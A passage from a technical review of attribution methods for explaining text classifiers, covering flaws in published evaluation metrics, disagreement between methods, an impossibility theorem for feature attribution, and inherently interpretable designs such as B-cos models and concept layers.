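The robustness metric uses absolute changes, so it depends on the scale of the scores. A drop in a word's score from 0.30 to 0.15 counts as a change of 0.15, while a drop in an attention weight from 0.010 to 0.001 counts as only 0.009, even though the first is a 50% drop and the second a 90% drop. Dividing all of a method's scores by 100 would make it look 100 times as robust without changing how it ranks the words. Mersha and colleagues describe no step that puts the methods on a common scale.

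Averaging the change over tokens favors attention on long texts. The attention weights from one token add up to 1, so even if all the attention moves to different tokens, the total change can't exceed 2, and the average change in a 200-token review can't exceed 0.01. Attention's robustness scores on IMDB, from 0.0020 to 0.0073, are therefore weak evidence of stability, even though they are far lower than LRP's 0.9124. On a 20-token tweet the limit is 0.1, so attention's scores of about 0.001 to 0.005 on tweets are somewhat better evidence.

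The formula also has the odd effect of penalizing a method for giving a high score to a word that the tester then removes. It treats the removed word's new score as zero, so the whole original score counts as a change.

### Consistency with attention

Mersha and colleagues compute consistency by comparing two models with the same architecture. For each text, they measure the distance between the models' attention weights and the distance between their explanations. Consistency is the rank correlation between these two distances over all the texts.

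When the explanation consists of attention weights, both distances are the same number, so the correlation has to be 1. Attention's score of 0.9999 on every model and dataset therefore follows from the metric's definition. Other methods score higher when their explanations vary as attention does. This makes sense only if attention reflects the model's reasoning, which critics of attention dispute. Atanasova and colleagues used internal activations instead, so their version doesn't guarantee any tested method a perfect score.

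Grad-CAM's scores of −0.83 to −0.97 are also misleading. Mersha and colleagues interpret them as poor consistency, but a method unrelated to attention would score around 0. A correlation of −0.97 indicates a strong inverse relationship. Mixing up similarity and distance could explain the negative sign, since one falls as the other rises. The paper mentions both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as ways to compare the models.

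### Contrastivity without a test of correctness

The contrastivity metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another:

KL = Σ_i P_i · log(P_i / Q_i)

Here P_i and Q_i are the importance of word *i* for the two classes. The formula only works with positive numbers that add up to 1, but most of the methods produce both positive and negative scores. The paper doesn't specify how to convert them, and the choice of conversion can determine the result.

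Suppose two words score 0.6 and −0.2 for "positive" and, as is natural with two classes, −0.6 and 0.2 for "negative". Taking absolute values makes the two distributions identical, so the divergence is 0. A softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares, gives a divergence of 0.30, or 8.0 if all the scores are ten times as large. A conversion like softmax would therefore favor methods that produce large scores. LRP can produce very large ones, which would worsen its robustness results and might improve its contrastivity results.

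High contrastivity also doesn't mean either explanation is right, since two random heat maps would differ too. Low contrastivity is more informative. Attention weights don't depend on the class, so attention's last place on this measure is justified.

### Combined scores that don't add up

Mersha and colleagues combine the four metrics with equal weights, after reversing robustness so that higher is better:

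combined score = (agreement + consistency + contrastivity + 1 − robustness) / 4

For LRP with DeBERTa-xlarge on IMDB, this gives

(0.1984 + 0.9887 + 0.9371 + 1 − 0.9124) / 4 = 0.553

but the paper prints 0.6809. The right-hand column below is arithmetic from the paper's own tables, not a published result.

| Method, DeBERTa-xlarge on IMDB | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.8611 | 0.881 |
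| SHAP | 0.7427 | 0.743 |
| Gradient times input | 0.7062 | 0.597 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6965 | 0.251 |
| LRP | 0.6809 | 0.553 |
| Attention | 0.5442 | 0.524 |

Only 15 of the 60 printed combined scores match the formula. Some errors have recognizable causes. Grad-CAM with TinyBERT on IMDB should score 0.1824, but the table gives 0.6621, which results only if one drops the minus sign from its consistency score of −0.9593. The correct value is listed under the tweets instead. SHAP has identical combined scores on IMDB and the tweets for the first four models, although its underlying scores differ.

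The minus sign greatly affects Grad-CAM's score. With DeBERTa-xlarge on IMDB, its recomputed score is 0.251, the lowest of the six. If the sign is a mistake in how the paper measured distance, the score would be 0.738, almost equal to SHAP's.

The errors don't change which method wins overall. After recomputation, LIME still leads in nine of the ten columns. The exception is the smaller BERT on the tweets, where SHAP scores 0.769 and LIME 0.755.

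*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same scores for LIME, SHAP, LRP and attention and adds integrated gradients. All ten combined scores for integrated gradients are 0.03 to 0.19 higher than the formula gives. This companion paper cites the *Knowledge-Based Systems* version of the first study but still prints 0.6809 for LRP. The figures above come from the January 2025 preprint, so the combined scores are worth checking against the journal's tables before citing them.

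### Why LIME and gradient times input changed places

For BERT on the tweets, the unsigned version of gradient times input averaged 0.754 in 2020, and LIME averaged 0.553. In the 2025 study, the recomputed scores for the smaller BERT are 0.607 for gradient times input and 0.755 for LIME.

The choice of reduction alone could explain the reversal. Mersha and colleagues don't state which one they used. If they used the usual dot product, the corresponding figure from 2020 is 0.307, also well below LIME's 0.553. The two studies would then agree about these two methods, and the conflict would come from using one name for both the signed and the unsigned version.

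The 2020 and 2025 studies also measure different things. The 2020 property most like the 2025 metric is agreement with people, and LIME did well on it. It scored 0.745 on the tweets, compared with 0.726 for the gradient norm and 0.573 for a random ranking. Other properties must have pulled LIME's average down. The 2025 study has no counterpart to the deletion test, where the gradient methods were strongest.

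Even the two agreement scores aren't comparable. Atanasova and colleagues compared rankings with the phrases supplied with the dataset, which cover about half the words of an average tweet. For a 20-word tweet with ten words marked, the worst possible ranking has an ordinary average precision of 0.33. Gradient times input scored 0.097 with BERT in 2025, below that minimum. The 2025 scoring uses five words and the exact-rank rule, under which a random order of the correct words averages 0.12, so 0.097 is bad but not unusual.

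Where the two studies conflict, the 2020 study deserves more weight because it tests faithfulness directly, averages over several trained models, and uses a consistency metric that doesn't favour one method by definition. But it doesn't cover attention, LRP, Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, so it can't confirm or refute most of the 2025 ranking.

### ExpNet against twelve methods and random guessing

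A newer comparison comes from Mihaila, whose small network, ExpNet, predicts human highlights from attention weights. It takes 24 attention weights per token, has 16 hidden units and outputs one probability, for a total of 417 parameters. Mihaila used three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain and CoLA, where BERT classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. He trained ExpNet on two datasets at a time and tested it on the third.

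The table shows F1 scores for agreement with the marked words. GAE combines attention weights with their gradients.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| GAE | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
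| Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random guessing | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

Mihaila reports that ExpNet beat all thirteen baselines on every dataset. One baseline is random guessing, whose reported score on CoLA is higher than those of all twelve real methods. Judging by the separate precision and recall figures, the random scores for CoLA and HateXplain appear to have been swapped. With the scores swapped back, random guessing would still beat nine of the twelve methods on HateXplain. A method can apparently rank high in this comparison without being very good at finding the marked words.

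The rules for selecting words also favoured ExpNet. It marks every word with a predicted probability above 0.5, so the number of marked words can vary with the text. The other methods had to mark a fixed number of words per text, which was 3 for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain. On CoLA, 15 words was usually the whole sentence. Raw attention had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.214 there, as it would if it marked every word. The CoLA scores are therefore almost useless for judging how well the standard methods rank words.

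On SST-2, ExpNet's precision was 0.285, against 0.408 for LIME, while its recall was 0.660, against 0.301. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of words a method marked relative to the number people marked, which was 2.3 for ExpNet and 0.74 for LIME. Much of ExpNet's lead on SST-2 may therefore come from marking about three times as many words as LIME. Mihaila also used the area under the ROC curve, a ranking measure that needs no cut-off. By that measure, ExpNet came first on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods were slightly ahead on CoLA and HateXplain.

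More fundamentally, ExpNet is trained on human highlights and scored on how well it matches them. Its training labels for SST-2 and CoLA came from a language model that imitated annotators. Mihaila defends the focus on plausibility by noting, fairly, that deletion tests produce out-of-distribution inputs and can be circular. But agreement with people still isn't evidence of what BERT did. The training and test texts also include only correct predictions, so the scores don't cover the errors that a developer most needs to understand.

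LIME's results here cast some doubt on its dominance in 2025. It was among the best standard methods on SST-2 but did worse than raw attention on HateXplain, and its highest score was 0.347. The metric is different, but a method that matched people almost perfectly would have scored higher on any reasonable measure.

ExpNet is much faster than SHAP and LIME, though slower than raw attention. It explained 13.9 texts per second, compared with 1.07 for SHAP, 0.12 for LIME and 19.2 for raw attention. A developer who only wants to show users which words a person would consider relevant could reasonably choose ExpNet, as long as nobody presents its output as a record of the model's reasoning.

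### Benchmarking toolkits

Toolkits let developers compare explanation methods on their own model instead of relying on published rankings. ferret, which Attanasio and colleagues introduced in 2022, works with models from Hugging Face and offers five attribution methods and six metrics. Captum, a more general library, has 22 methods but only two metrics.

Dhaini and colleagues built EvalxNLP to extend this approach. Its eight methods include a version of SHAP that also scores interactions between words, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input and distributes the difference backwards to the tokens. The toolkit measures faithfulness, plausibility and complexity, or how widely an explanation spreads its scores. It uses entropy to measure complexity. For a 20-word text, entropy is 0 if one word has all the importance and about 3.0 if all the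 words have equal shares.

In a case study on Movie Reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, DeepLIFT was the most faithful method overall, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP's explanations best matched people's. These differences are unsurprising because the three properties are largely independent. For example, a heat map that always puts all its weight on the first word would get a perfect complexity score even if it were unfaithful to the model.

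DeepLIFT's win is hard to interpret. It was strongest on the soft erasure metrics, which Dhaini and colleagues chose because they consider the usual comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests inaccurate. But Huang and Chan showed with decoders that soft erasure results can depend on the overall level of a method's scores.

Using one toolkit removes accidental differences between experiments, such as two teams counting words differently, but results still depend on settings such as the reduction, the baseline input and the substitute for deleted words. If a default setting makes a method perform worse, every study that uses it will report the same poor result, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

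The training text can matter too. In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned encoders on sentences, news articles and reviews that software had rewritten to protect people's privacy. The effect on explanation quality depended on the task, the rewriting method and the explanation method. A developer who trains on altered text should therefore compare explanation methods on the resulting model.

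### Winners and likely reasons

The table lists these comparisons alongside the main tests of faithfulness on encoders. The reasons in the last column are inferences from how each test works, and few of the studies tested those reasons directly.

| Study | Test | Winner | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues, BERT | Average of five properties | Gradient methods with the L2 norm on two tasks, LIME on one | The norm prevents positive and negative coordinates from cancelling |
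| Mersha and colleagues, five encoders | Expert rankings, change after edits, match with attention, contrast between classes | LIME | High expert agreement and small changes in its scores, with no deletion test |
| Mihaila, BERT | F1 with marked words | ExpNet | It learns from such marks and chooses how many words to select |
| Dhaini and colleagues, XLM-RoBERTa | Soft erasure and other deletion tests | DeepLIFT | Unclear; the level of its scores may help |
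| The same study | Agreement with marked words | SHAP | Unclear; the model may rely on words that people would mark |
| Bastings and colleagues, BERT | Finding planted tokens | Gradient, L2 norm | The planted tokens have strong effects, and an unsigned score can't put them last |
| Madsen and colleagues, RoBERTa | Deletion after masked fine-tuning | Signed occlusion among the standard methods | Its scores come from the same operation as the test, on a model trained to handle masks |
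| Edin and colleagues, encoders and GPT-2 | Normalized deletion test | DecompX | It follows each token's signed contribution through the whole model |
| Wilming and colleagues, BERT | Share of attribution on changed words | Integrated gradients | The measure penalizes methods that give every word some importance |

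## Disagreement, instability and the mathematical limits of attribution

Different explanation methods usually give different explanations of the same prediction. Developers can't resolve the disagreement by choosing the method with the best published score, because the ranking changes with the model and the test. How serious the disagreement is depends on whether the methods are meant to measure the same thing.

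### How far methods agree on one prediction

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared six ways of scoring tokens on DistilBERT, an encoder, and on a bidirectional LSTM. They trained three versions of each model on each of five datasets and explained 500 test texts per version. They measured agreement with the Kendall correlation, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At a correlation of 0.05, two methods order 52.5% of the pairs the same way, barely more than the 50% expected from random rankings. At 0.87, they order 93.5% the same way.

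The table shows some of the results for single sentences (SST-2) and sentence pairs (MNLI). Grad-SHAP estimates Shapley values using integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP estimates them using DeepLIFT. "Attention" refers to attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the LSTM.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST-2 | LSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MNLI | LSTM, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
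| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

On DistilBERT, the only correlations above 0.3 were between a method and the version of SHAP built on it. Explanations of the LSTM agreed with each other much more, especially for single texts.

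The figures for DistilBERT probably overstate the conflict somewhat. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline input, which has worked badly for integrated gradients on encoders in other tests. The Kendall correlation also weights the order of two unimportant words as heavily as the order of two important ones. In one SST-2 sentence, the average correlation between the methods was only 0.01, yet every method except integrated gradients highlighted the word "technically".

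### What practitioners do about conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they did not count a difference in size as disagreement. Instead, they compared which five to ten features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

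Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose two methods explain why a message from a tenant is "urgent", and each returns three top words:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaking (+) | baby (+) |
| 2 | baby (+) | leaking (+) |
| 3 | boiler (−) | boiler (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of top words that the methods have in common, here 3/3. Rank agreement also requires the same position, which only "boiler" has, so it is 1/3. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same position, and is 2/3. Signed rank agreement requires both, and no word qualifies, so it is 0. A developer could describe these two explanations as identical or as completely different, depending on the measure.

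When an LSTM classified news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The texts averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would score about 0.02. Even the gradient and gradient times input, which are closely related methods, had a feature agreement of only 0.61, where chance is 0.25. The methods therefore still disagree when only the top words are compared, at least for this model.

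The size of the units seems to matter too. On photographs divided into regions, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90, far higher than on text. Krishna and colleagues also found less disagreement on tables with a few columns than on text, and suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features.

They then showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from seven features. When the explanations disagreed, participants had to say which one they would rely on and why. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

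One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the other it counted against refusal. The interviewee concluded that the prediction could be trusted under the first explanation but not the second. But the conflict gave no reason to believe either. Preferring the first because it makes sense is a judgement of plausibility, and it would hide the kind of fault in the model that the second might have revealed.

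### Does disagreement mean that a method is wrong?

Low correlations between attribution methods do not by themselves show that most of the methods are unfaithful, because the methods may measure different things. If two methods measure the same thing about a prediction and contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

The usual reply is that the methods measure different things. Occlusion and Shapley, for example, gave "bad" in "not bad" scores of opposite sign, and both calculations were correct. Sarpong and Commey take this view furthest. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. Neely and colleagues similarly doubt that there is one ideal ranking of tokens that all others should match.

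This reply holds for many conflicts, but disagreement is good evidence of error when two methods estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to estimate Shapley values, yet their rankings on DistilBERT were almost unrelated. Unless they used different reference inputs, at least one of them must estimate those values badly.

If "importance" means something different for each method, as the reply implies, a heat map tells the reader very little unless it is labeled with what it measures. A developer who wants to know what would happen without a certain word isn't helped by a correct answer about infinitely small changes to its embedding.

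Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree because they share most of their calculation, so a bad baseline would distort both. Neely and colleagues therefore advise against judging attention by its correlation with other methods. Their recommendation to check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task is less convincing, because this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

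### When a seed or an edit changes the heat map

Explanations can also conflict when the method stays the same. A developer might fine-tune the model again with another random seed, or a tenant might write "dripping" instead of "leaking". The prediction is still "urgent", but the heat map looks different.

Zafar and colleagues measured such changes by comparing encoders that started from different random output layers. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the similarities they found correspond to two encoders' explanations sharing about 4.0 of their top five tokens when computed with the gradient norm, and 3.6 with integrated gradients. Two random rankings would share 1.25. The explanations were fairly stable, but retraining would typically replace one or two of the top five tokens.

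When a heat map changes, the model may be working differently, or only the explanation may have changed. Two models with the same accuracy may have learned different rules. Suppose that "superb" and "excellent" always occur together in the training reviews. One training run could produce a model that relies only on "superb", and another a model that relies only on "excellent". The correct scores for the two words are then (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. A method that gave both models the same scores would be stable but wrong about at least one of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions for the same input, so even a faithful explanation depends on which model the training produced.

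Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that this conflict is general and that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. "Complete" here presumably means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the output. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and needs outside checking, but the example of "superb" and "excellent" makes the claim believable. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble. If that means averaging over the two models here, both words get 0.5. These scores describe the training procedure reasonably well, but they are wrong for both models, and a developer deploys only one of them.

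In other cases only the explanation has changed. This is clearest when the model and the text stay the same, so any difference must come from the method. For example, KernelSHAP's explanations vary between runs, and choosing a different baseline input can also change an explanation.

Gradients can also change sharply while the output hardly moves, as the following function shows:

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

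The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the slope, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. Two almost identical inputs can therefore have gradients of opposite sign. Each gradient is correct for a tiny change in x, but neither helps predict how the output changes when x rises from 1 to 2. Replacing a word moves its embedding by a large step, so an edit that preserves the meaning can change a gradient-based heat map even if the model's output is about the same for both words. Integrated gradients removes most of this effect by averaging gradients along a path.

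A developer can tell the two cases apart by masking words in both versions of the text. Suppose a tenant writes "dripping" instead of "leaking", and the heat map's emphasis moves from "leaking" to "boiler" while the model outputs 0.96 both times. In the original message, masking "leaking" lowers the probability by 0.40. If masking "dripping" in the new version lowers it by only 0.02 and masking "boiler" lowers it by 0.35, the model relies on different words and the new heat map is right. If masking "dripping" still lowers it by 0.40, the model's behaviour is the same in this respect but the explanation has changed. The usual doubts about masked text apply, so it is safer to repeat the test with ordinary neutral words in place of [MASK].

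The consistency measures of Atanasova and colleagues roughly make this comparison by relating changes in the explanation to changes in the model's activations. Rewarding stability alone would be a mistake, because an explanation that did not depend on the model could be perfectly stable.

Sarpong and Commey also warn that people can deliberately make attributions misleading while barely changing the predictions.

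### An impossibility theorem

The conflicts so far might seem to call for a better method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods, no refinement can guarantee useful answers to some of the most common questions. The theorem assumes the following:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores have the right total.
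- The method is linear. If one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, a model's behaviour near the input must not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a method with these two properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their questions include how the output responds to small changes to the input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what change would get a person a different decision.

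A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the score, which has to be f(2) − f(0). Here are four possible models:

| Model | f(x) for x below 1 | f(x) for x of 1 or more | Score at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x − 1 | x − 1 | 2 | output rises |
| B | 1 − x | x − 1 | 0 | output rises |
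| C | 3 − 3x | x − 1 | −2 | output rises |
| D | 3x − 1 | 3 − x | 2 | output falls |

Models A, B and C are identical for every input of 1 or more, yet their scores are 2, 0 and −2. The differences come entirely from what the models do near the baseline. Models A and D have the same score, but raising x has opposite effects on their outputs.

Now suppose a user sees the score of 2 and has to say whether raising x would raise the output. Any rule based only on the score must treat A and D alike. If the user follows a rule and answers "rises" with probability p, they are right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model D. Averaged over the two models, every such rule is right half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

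With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Under integrated gradients or SHAP, adding a function of one feature to the model changes only that feature's score. Changes to the model far from the input, made one feature at a time, can therefore give the scores any desired values without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

The theorem itself is about continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested its consequences on tables and images. The embeddings of an encoder are continuous, so integrated gradients fits the setting. Users more often ask about whole words, but the same ambiguity is easy to construct there. Compare the classifier of "not bad" from earlier with a second one:

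| Words left in place | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both classifiers have Shapley values of +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". Hiding "bad" lowers the first classifier's output from 0.70 to 0.40 and raises the second's from 0.70 to 0.75. Someone who knows only the Shapley values can't tell whether hiding "bad" will raise or lower the output. More samples or a faster estimator would not help, because these values are already exact.

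This worst-case result shows that any rule for interpreting the scores will fail on some models, not that the scores are worthless for the models people train. A trained classifier may be smooth enough between the baseline and the input for the scores to be informative, and experiments such as those with planted tokens can show where a method works. But completeness, which its supporters often present as a reason to trust a method, doesn't guarantee that the method's scores are informative.

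The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties. The plain gradient and occlusion, for example, are not complete. The gradient gives the correct answer to the question about raising x in all four models, though only for small changes. Occlusion measures the effect of hiding "bad" exactly, because its score is defined as that effect. Both methods may fail on other questions.

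### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. Running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then answer the question better than many complex attribution methods. For example, two model calls are enough to check whether hiding the word "bad" would lower the probability.

The housing association could test its suspicion about "portal" this way. It would collect 500 old messages that the model marked as urgent and that end with "Sent via portal", delete that line from each, and count how many the model still marks as urgent. If 400 of them lose the label, the model depends on the line. The test takes at most 1,000 model calls, a fifth of what LIME used for a single explanation in its timing example. The shortened messages also look like ordinary text, unlike most of the inputs LIME creates. CEBaB's edited reviews apply the same idea to concepts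 such as food and service.

A direct test can only check for a shortcut that someone has thought of. The association would not test "portal" unless it already suspected the word, and an encoder might rely on any of thousands of words. Attribution methods are still useful for suggesting candidates, provided that a developer then tests those candidates on the model. A few false alarms are acceptable for this purpose, as long as the method does not regularly miss the real shortcut.

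Answering a question about a single word takes very few model calls, but answering one about every combination of words takes as many as computing exact Shapley values. Some questions are also hard to turn into edits to the text. For example, it isn't obvious how to remove sarcasm from a review and leave everything else unchanged.

### B-cos language models

Others have concluded that the model should change instead of the explainer. Masked fine-tuning is a mild version that only teaches an encoder to handle missing words. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and alters the calculations inside BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

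They start from the observation that a network's output for one particular input x can be written approximately as

f(x) = W(x) · x + b(x)

where the weights W and the bias b both depend on x. The product W(x) · x divides neatly among the input tokens, but the bias belongs to none of them. Wang and colleagues therefore remove all the bias terms, as well as the activation function in the output layers. They also replace every linear unit with a B-cos unit, which calculates

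output = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. They use B = 1.5, which shrinks the output when the two vectors point in different directions. If w is (1, 0), the inputs (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5. The first is aligned with w and produces 5 for any B. The second has a cosine of 0.6, so its output falls from 3 to 3 × √0.6 = 2.32. To produce large outputs, training has to turn the weights towards the patterns that matter for the task, which should leave less noise in the explanation.

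After these changes, the model needs fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues start from the pre-trained encoder, so one round of training both adapts it to the new units and teaches it the task. A token's attribution score is then its share of W(x) · x for the predicted class, and the scores add up to the logit.

BERT's accuracy fell by at most about 1% on news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HateXplain), but on IMDB it fell from 94.06% to 89.85%. The IMDB error rate therefore rose by about 70%, which would be hard to accept in many applications. Extra pre-training after the conversion brought IMDB accuracy back to 91.75%.

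These are the comprehensiveness scores for BERT, in percentage points:

| Explanation and model | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos explanation, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the average gain of 14.63 points over the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT, but that comparison is between different models. Edin and colleagues showed that a model can score higher merely because it relies on fewer tokens, and B-cos training pushes models to rely on fewer tokens. On the same B-cos model, the average gain over the best post-hoc method is 8.7 points. This is still a clear improvement, though those tests left out DecompX, one of the strongest methods on ordinary BERT.

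Another test joined passages from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the passage from that class. B-cos explanations scored 87.9 on AG News and 77.6 on HateXplain, higher than every post-hoc method. On IMDB they scored 70.3, slightly below the 71.3 of sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT, so the claim that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful is a little too strong.

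Five annotators also rated explanations of 50 predictions and found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than those from three post-hoc methods. Computing B-cos explanations takes about a tenth of the time and a seventeenth of the memory that DecompX needs.

B-cos conversion can strengthen biases in the data. In the HateXplain test set, 49% of posts containing the word "black" have the positive label. Ordinary BERT assigned that label to 53% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 to 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 to 74%. Wang and colleagues correctly argue that better explanations make such a bias easier to find, but it would be better if the conversion did not strengthen it.

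B-cos explanations have the same limit as DecompX's, even though their sum is exact. W(x) contains the attention weights and cosines for the given text. Removing a word also changes W(x), so the word's score need not equal the effect of removing it. The explanation accurately summarizes the model's calculation for one input, but it isn't guaranteed to show what the model would do with another.

### Building concepts into a generative model

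*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* introduces Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model from Guide Labs that generates text in blocks. Because the model is not an encoder, the paper's results apply to classifiers like BERT only by analogy.

Its design starts from a definition of faithfulness that specifies the permitted changes in advance, such as masking a token or switching off a concept. An explanation is faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how these changes affect the output, and if the model was trained to handle them. This is close to the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues, since the developer must state which question the scores are meant to answer. For input words, the resulting method is occlusion with [MASK], applied to a model trained with masked inputs throughout.

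For concepts, the model has an extra layer before the output. The logit for a word y is

logit(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c is the contribution of concept c and ρ is the part that no concept accounts for. If cooking contributes 2.0, tourism 0.9 and the remainder 0.5, the logit is 3.4, and removing tourism's contribution lowers it by exactly 0.9. The model remains flexible below this layer, but the last step is a plain sum, so the ambiguity in the theorem can't arise for this particular change. Guide Labs assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them.

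By Guide Labs' own measurements, the model's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the concept layer and how much from the shorter training. In smaller experiments, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts better and routed more of their output through them. These results don't show that the layer's explanations would be better than those of a good post-hoc method in the same test.

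Concept scores can sum exactly even if the concepts' labels are wrong. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of switching it off, but a reader who trusted the label would misunderstand what the model was using. With a fixed list, models from two training runs are explained using the same concepts, but one may still rely on a concept that the other ignores.

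The same kind of layer would suit an encoder, and researchers first proposed it in 2020 for classifiers. A restaurant-review model could predict ratings for food, service, ambiance and noise, then add up their contributions to get the number of stars. CEBaB has the labels to train such a model. For most classification tasks, somebody would first have to choose the concepts and label thousands of texts with them.
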